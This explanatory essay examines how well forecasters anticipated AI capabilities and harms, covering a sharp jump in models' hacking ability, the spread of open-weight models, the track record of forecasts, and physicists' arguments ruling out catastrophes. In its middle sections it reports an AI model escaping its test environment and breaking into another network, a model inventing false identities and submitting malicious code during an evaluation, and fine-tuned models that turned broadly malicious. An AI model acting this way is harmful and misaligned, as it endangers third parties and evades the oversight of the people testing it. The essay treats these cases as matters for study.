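Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company judges catastrophic risks and decides what precautions a model needs. Under that policy, the system card considers chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their makers' intentions, and the automation of AI research, and it concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. A footnote adds that the decision to limit release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic wrote the policy to catch dangerous capabilities,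 but its staff restricted this model on their own judgement after seeing what it could do. Predicting a type of danger is of limited use if nobody has decided in advance how to respond to it.

Some experts suspected exaggeration. The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear jump in the model's ability to write exploits, but a much less certain one in its ability to find flaws. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a startup, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

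The number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free use into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The sceptics therefore have a fairly strong case about the discovery of flaws, but a weaker one about exploits, because the ExploitBench results came from a test built by outsiders, who also verified Anthropic's runs.

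### Whether anyone foresaw it

Anthropic described "a striking leap" with Mythos Preview, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) described a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Both descriptions fit AISI's results on a 32-step simulated attack. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which looks like steady progress, but it was also the first model to finish the attack. As with emergent abilities in general, the size of the jump depends on what researchers measure, in this case steps or completed attacks.

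AISI had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, and anyone who followed its results would have expected more capable models, even without knowing how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, and before April 2025 none could complete a task that AISI rated as expert. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert tasks.

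People had also warned of the danger years earlier, but their forecasts were less precise about which part of the work AI would speed up. Earlier models were already fairly good at finding flaws, and Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in turning known flaws into working exploits.

Models improved at hacking faster than even people measuring their progress expected. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete reliably was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over the next two months, a doubling time of 4.7 months implied growth of about 34 per cent (2^(2/4.7) ≈ 1.34), and one of 8 months implied about 19 per cent. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded both projections. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight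 hours.

Figures from another group, Lyptus Research, help show the size of the miss. Lyptus tested models with ten security professionals and found that the length of tasks the models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take about three hours. Even at AISI's faster rate, two more months would have raised that length to four hours. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different tasks.

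Epoch AI estimates that the model's exploit-writing ability was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. A forecaster who trusted the trend would therefore have expected such a model in about November 2026. That forecast would have been accurate enough for a government planning over a decade, but not for a company that takes half a year to replace old software.

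Outsiders also had outdated information. When Anthropic described the limits of Opus 4.6 in March, its employees were already using an early version of Mythos Preview, a stronger model that readers could not have known about.

The system card complicates the account of broad progress on three fronts, because specific research results may have been responsible. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one measure of overall capability. By that measure, its models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to particular advances by human researchers, which it keeps secret. Nobody outside the company could have looked for these advances. They also seem to have raised capability in general, so a reviewer who saw them would have faced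 the same difficulty as with a better optimiser.

### How comparable models spread

In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already came close to Mythos Preview on several tests. Governments tried to prepare for more such models. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to act. The same month, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos.

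Such orders do not work on open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take back the copies. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that the estimate might not hold after jumps as large as those of April.

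For a while the gap looked larger. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. A joint British and American study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it well below the leading models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 produced no full exploits for 41 flaws in V8, while the strongest models produced about 20.

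By December, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found that it performed as well as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on AISI's new simulated networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed one attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, a difference too small to mean much. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Cheng and colleagues' forecast of when such models would spread was therefore close, although the arrival of Mythos Preview had come as a surprise.

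The record of harm is harder to interpret. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign in autumn 2025 that AI carried out almost entirely on its own, an AI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into another organisation's network, and reported attacks on several government bodies in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has some incentive to overstate the threat. The espionage campaign came before Mythos Preview, which suggests that attackers did not need the most capable model to do damage.

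Some of the harm involved no malicious user. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during an AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 invented false identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. An estimate of uplift would have missed this, because uplift measures how much a model helps a person who wants to do harm.

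October brought so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called it "Black October". One group, known as PHP2Shell, affected PHP, a language used by a large share of the world's websites.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less fine. He believed that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and that little had changed more than a month after its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by the argument but said he was nervous and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. He wrote that the trouble had so far affected only those who run large digital products. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, which seemed to him like the system working. Epoch AI had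 used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox, he noted, but finding an exploit is only one of several steps needed to do harm.

The absence of a catastrophe supports Lambert's view. But defenders had a few months' head start, so it does not show what would have happened if anyone could have downloaded such a model in April, before Anthropic's partners began patching.

Meanwhile the strongest models moved further ahead. Most simulated company networks used for testing have a deliberately planted way in, but AISI built one called Zero Energy without one. It tested OpenAI's models there with their safeguards disabled (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, once in just over five hours and for about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had expected the test to hold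 "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9 adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching, so the result does not mean that a member of the public could do the same to a real company.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had made a more general case for looking beyond the model in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. In outline, they argue:

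1. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and against what defences.
2. A model usually has little reliable information about any of these.
3. Therefore, nobody can make a model safe, or show that it is safe, by working on the model alone.
4. Therefore, most defences against misuse belong outside the model.

Fraudulent email is a clear example. A polite message asking an employee to look at an invoice is harmless if the invoice is real, but a fraudulent message may use the same words. A model that refused to write such messages would be of little use in an office. Email filters can check the sender and the link, information the model doesn't have.

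The events of 2026 support much of this. The same skill let Mythos Preview write both exploits and patches, so its effect depended on who had access. Defences mattered at least as much. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that a large fraction of real harm comes from publicly known flaws that some users have not yet patched. An exploit for such a flaw can do severe damage to a hospital, but only if the hospital has not installed the update. AISI likewise declined to conclude from its tests on simulated networks that a model could break into a well-defended network.

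The usual reply is that some capabilities are dangerous in almost any context. A few specialised laboratories might have a proper use for a model that could guide an untrained person through every step of making a highly transmissible pathogen, but it would be dangerous in the hands of nearly anyone else. Defences could not adapt in days, as software sometimes can, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Even a developer that knew little about the users could see that it should not release such a model to everyone.

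Wide release also tends to bring a model into every context. Suppose one user in a million has both the wish and the opportunity to do serious harm with it. If 1,000 people use the model, there is about a one in a thousand chance that such a person is among them. If 10 million people use it, we should expect ten. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about context still holds, but with that many users, the model is nearly certain to be used in a dangerous context.

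Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to put defences outside the model suits some kinds of release better than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block accounts and vary access, as Anthropic later did when it divided its programme for security teams into three tiers. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things, so the people who might be attacked have to protect themselves.

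Hacking lies somewhere between fraudulent emails and pandemic pathogens. Most requests to find a flaw in a program are legitimate, and defenders can respond quickly if they have the staff and the money. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Organisations could do that without predicting which model attackers would use. A hospital that installs updates promptly is better protected against exploits for known flaws, whichever model writes them.

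## How accurate past forecasts of AI capabilities and dangers have been

One surprise, even one as large as Claude Mythos Preview, is not enough to judge forecasters by. Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of people for numerical predictions about AI and later compared them with what happened. Most of these predictions concern scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Far fewer concern dangerous capabilities, and hardly anyone has predicted harm precisely enough for others to check. It helps to assess these kinds of prediction separately, because people who underestimate benchmark scores may still overestimate what those scores will lead to.

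### Benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts.

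Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. Better models raise all four scores at once, so it is fairer to count one large mistake about the pace of AI than four separate ones. Treating the outcomes as independent would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

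The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Their error about AI therefore did not come from a general reluctance to expect change.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate participants did not agree about catastrophe, so governments cannot simply defer to them.

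Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reports that he underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which was set up to collect monthly forecasts from 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. His forecast was more bullish than most, but models had already reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025, and they reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

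Other forecasts missed by similar margins. Todd expected models to score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they scored 53 per cent a year earlier. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026.

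Todd attributes part of his error to assuming linear growth, when benchmark scores tend to grow exponentially at first. A score that starts at 2 per cent and doubles every six months reaches 32 per cent in two years, but a forecaster who sees the first rise from 2 to 4 and adds two points every six months will expect only 10. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one.

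His scoring is informal, and he is generous to the company leaders. By his account, what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months, and an error of up to threefold matters to anyone planning a defence. Some forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

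Forecasts made a year ahead by people who follow the field closely have been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most of these people came from the audience of AI Digest, a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
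|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark and the one most directly related to a danger. Some of those who explained their answers had not extrapolated the trend. Others thought companies would not report high hacking scores, to avoid scrutiny, so they were partly predicting what companies would report rather than what the models could do.

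### Dangerous capabilities

Forecasters in the same survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and 65 per cent for models acting autonomously. Both ratings rose. The forecasters gave only a 30 per cent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it rose too. Epoch AI thinks this forecast was too low mainly because the forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology. These ratings are an imperfect measure of danger, because a company may raise one as a precaution when its tests cannot rule the danger out.

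The most careful forecasting study of a dangerous capability, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, also concerns biological risk. Researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly probability of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong.

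A yearly risk of 0.3 per cent adds up to about 3 per cent over ten years, and a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent adds up to about 14 per cent. For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, the difference of 1.2 percentage points in yearly risk amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

The median respondent did not expect AI to pass the test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, months after the survey. The experts had identified a warning sign and quantified it, but they expected it more than five years too late. A government that timed its safeguards to their forecast would not have had them in place when o3 matched the top team.

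The panel also thought that safeguards would lower the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Nobody can yet tell whether 1.5 per cent was a good estimate, because even if it was exactly right, more than 98 years out of 100 would pass without such an epidemic. A second study gives some reason to doubt the estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the virology test. The participants' median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The two panels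 had different members and answered slightly different questions, but the comparison suggests that people may react more strongly to a hypothetical result than to the same result once it has happened.

Parry and colleagues could also score forecasts against an actual outcome. Active Site, a nonprofit, had randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and given them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to rebuilding a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

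| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI, and the virologists were furthest off. The actual percentages correspond to about five successful people without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It does rule out a benefit close to the size implied by the virologists' forecasts for the AI group.

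In biology, forecasters underestimated how soon a model would answer difficult laboratory questions and overestimated how much such models would help novices do laboratory work. They would have made both errors if they assumed that written knowledge and practical skill are more closely linked than they are. A forecaster who corrected only the first error would overestimate the help to novices even more.

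Warnings from individuals are harder to score than answers to a survey. Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, asked when AI would have capabilities that could kill hundreds of people or do billions in damage. Referring to 2025, he wrote, "Unfortunately, the answer seems to be this year." *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such statements, judged this likely false because there was no strong indication that it had happened. But Brundage had predicted a capability, and the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that no model could have caused one. Anthropic employees were using Mythos Preview by late February 2026, so the warning may have been early by only a few months.

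### Harm

Some of the best-known warnings about AI concerned forged text and video. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared mass-produced fake news, but it found little misuse. Similar fears were more widespread before the 2024 elections. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation, including AI-generated falsehoods, as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

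AI did play a part in those elections. In January a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice in automated calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. But researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during the British, French and European elections, and no clear evidence that such content changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. These counts leave out undetected forgeries, and a small effect on votes is very hard to measure. Still, the harm was far less than the warnings had led people to expect.

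The harm chatbots might do to users' mental health received much less attention. By 2025 doctors and journalists were describing people whose chatbots had encouraged their delusions or deepened a suicidal crisis, and several bereaved families had sued OpenAI. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures do not establish that the chatbot caused their distress, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are mentally ill.

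At least one person, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. The main lists of AI dangers had concentrated on attackers and their victims, or on AI systems that escape control. In the cases that followed, there was often no attacker, and the user had gone to the chatbot for company or advice.

Missed harms are much easier to notice than false alarms. A missed harm has victims, dates and court cases, and people search old documents for someone who warned of it. When a predicted harm does not occur, there is no event to investigate. Few warnings give a deadline, so the people who made them can usually say that the danger has only been delayed. The losses from a false alarm, such as a useful tool that nobody built, are also hard to see.

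A good warning can look like a false alarm. If companies label forged images and election officials prepare voters for fake calls, the forgeries may fail because of the warning. Even without such precautions, many accurate warnings will be followed by no harm because the harms were unlikely. A forecaster who correctly gives 20 different harms a 5 per cent chance each should expect 19 of them not to happen. Critics could still use that record to dismiss the forecaster, while admirers could cite the one harm that occurred. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by fixing the questions, deadlines and scoring beforehand, but almost nobody does this for forecasts of harm.

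### A result that safety researchers did not expect

AI safety specialists can be surprised by experiments in their own field. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to programming requests with code that had security holes, without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. In about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of these, it gave malicious advice, praised Nazi leaders or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions.

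A second experiment narrowed down the cause by keeping the same insecure code but changing the requests, so that the user asked for the code for a class on computer security. This time the broad misbehaviour did not appear. A reviewer who checked only the code could not have told which set of examples would produce the misbehaviour.

Betley's team also tested whether other researchers could have predicted the result. Before releasing the paper, they showed researchers a long list of plausible experimental findings that included their own, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising. Surprise ratings are less precise than probabilities, but asking beforehand is much better than asking afterwards, when many people will feel that they knew all along.

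Specialists had not expected the effect, but once one experiment had revealed it, related cases became easier to find. Within months, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Researchers at OpenAI linked it to a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. Such experiments are therefore worth doing early, though they offer no way to foresee the next effect of this kind.

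### Whether AI forecasters help

AI systems have become good forecasters themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now probably level with superforecasters on its standard test. One of them breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points a question in the summer of 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

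Forecasters in these contests mostly predict whether a given event will happen by a given date. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how far their success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional ones. Questions about research are usually conditional. For example, a government may want to know how much the risk of an epidemic will rise if a laboratory publishes a method. If the laboratory keeps the method secret, nobody will learn what publication would have done.

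Quantities that grow fast and may suddenly stop growing are also hard to forecast. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the early figures from simulated epidemics and asked for a range of possible later values. In each simulation, infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the figures grew linearly before a similar fall, more capable models did better (+0.61).

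The stronger models recognised exponential growth more readily and stretched the top of their range to follow it. The effect depends on the scoring. Suppose an epidemic ends with 1,000 cases, and two models had both given a 95 per cent chance of more than 500. On that yes-or-no question they score the same. But one model had put its 90th percentile, the value it thought the total had a 90 per cent chance of staying below, at 2,000 cases, and the other at 100,000. A standard penalty for a 90th percentile that turns out too high is a tenth of the excess:

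- First model: 0.1 × (2,000 − 1,000) = 100
- Second model: 0.1 × (100,000 − 1,000) = 9,900

Most tests of AI forecasting use yes-or-no scores. When Merrill and colleagues calculated these scores from the same forecasts, the more capable models still looked better.

The pattern also appeared in real data. Across 1,339 measles seasons in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962, more capable models made better predictions two weeks ahead but worse ones 20 weeks ahead. Claude Opus 4.6's answer about Brazil's inflation in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its central estimate followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation. Some of these cases were chosen because the trend had broken, so they don't show how often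 such failures happen in practice.

Merrill and colleagues did not test forecasts of AI progress, but AI progress may well follow the same pattern. For the past two years, a forecaster who followed the faster trend would have beaten most of the people Todd scored, who expected the trend to slow. Following it would lead to large overestimates, though, if training ran short of money or electricity, or if the jump in 2026 was a delayed gain that companies cannot repeat. People who consult an AI forecaster about dangerous capabilities should therefore ask for the full range of outcomes and its reasons for expecting the trend to continue.

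## Whether theory can rule out a catastrophe in advance

A forecast gives a probability, and a disaster with a very low probability can still happen. Physicists have occasionally tried to go further and show before an experiment that it could not destroy the world. Their studies come closer to settling such a question than any work on AI has, and they give a fair idea of what a similar study of AI would need.

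### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. They concluded before the first test, in July 1945, that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb.

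Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse and loses it when fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The argument depends on one ratio:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction always dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch, and that each reaction releases as much energy as the most energetic likely reaction. Even then, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

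The margin was thin only just above 100 billion degrees, where the safety factor fell to about 1.6. But only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature, and in such a large fireball the electrons would also have lost energy in a way that the safety factor did not include.

Because the argument holds at any temperature, it covers every bomb, including those nobody had designed. But it assumes that the physicists had considered every important reaction. They admitted that some "less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility and called for more work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could ignite. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater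 contains.

### Particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together. Shortly before it opened in 2000, the physicist Frank Wilczek publicly discussed whether it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about safety then spread through the media.

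*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and a fourth author wrote for the laboratory, covers strangelets, black holes and a change in the vacuum. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision might tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

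Theory alone could not firmly exclude this, but nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have collided with one another throughout the history of the universe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the region whose effects would have reached us by now. None had changed the vacuum, so the chance per collision is probably not much above 1 in 10⁴⁷. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime:

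2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold for strangelets to cause a catastrophe: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the collider can make them, and they carry a negative charge. The reviewers gave reasons to doubt each condition. They also pointed to the Moon, whose surface has taken about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei without turning into strange matter.

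The evidence from the Moon had a gap, because a cosmic ray there hits a nucleus that is standing still, so whatever it makes flies on at high speed and may break up. RHIC's beams meet head on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Other physicists closed this gap with evidence from stars, but Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that all such empirical bounds could fail if strangelets had particularly unlucky properties. Jaffe and colleagues accepted this, writing that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and relied mainly on theory.

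The same issue arose for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, where the main worry was microscopic black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, began by counting the cosmic rays that have hit the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per cm² per second × 5 × 10¹⁸ cm² × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors. Cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of the whole programme more than 100,000 times. But a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the planet, while a slow one made at the LHC might stay and grow.

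Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, used three layers of argument to address whether black holes made in a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Well-supported theory implies that such black holes would decay at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and it has survived them. If they were both stable and neutral, they would still have been stopped by white dwarfs, burnt-out stars so dense that even a fast, neutral black hole could not get through. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can see old white dwarfs.

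All of these studies started with a precisely described physical process. They then applied theories that thousands of experiments had tested, and they stayed well inside the range where those theories work or went only slightly beyond it. The collider studies could also draw on natural collisions more energetic than the planned ones.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A study that puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion may itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the study's argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with A true or with A false, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

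P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The study gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then:

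P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The resulting probability of catastrophe is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the study is mistaken. That chance may be higher than the assumed one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

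The RHIC studies had a flaw of this kind. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year. By then, however, the collider had already run for five years with the uncorrected argument as evidence of its safety.

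Ord and colleagues argue that such risks can still be studied even if every argument might be flawed, because one argument may hold where another fails. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion. The three layers of the black-hole study work in this way. Independence is hard to get, though. If all the arguments share an assumption that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least one in ten thousand, however many there are.

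The formula also doesn't forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but there is no known way that it could, so holding on to it is just as likely to end the world.

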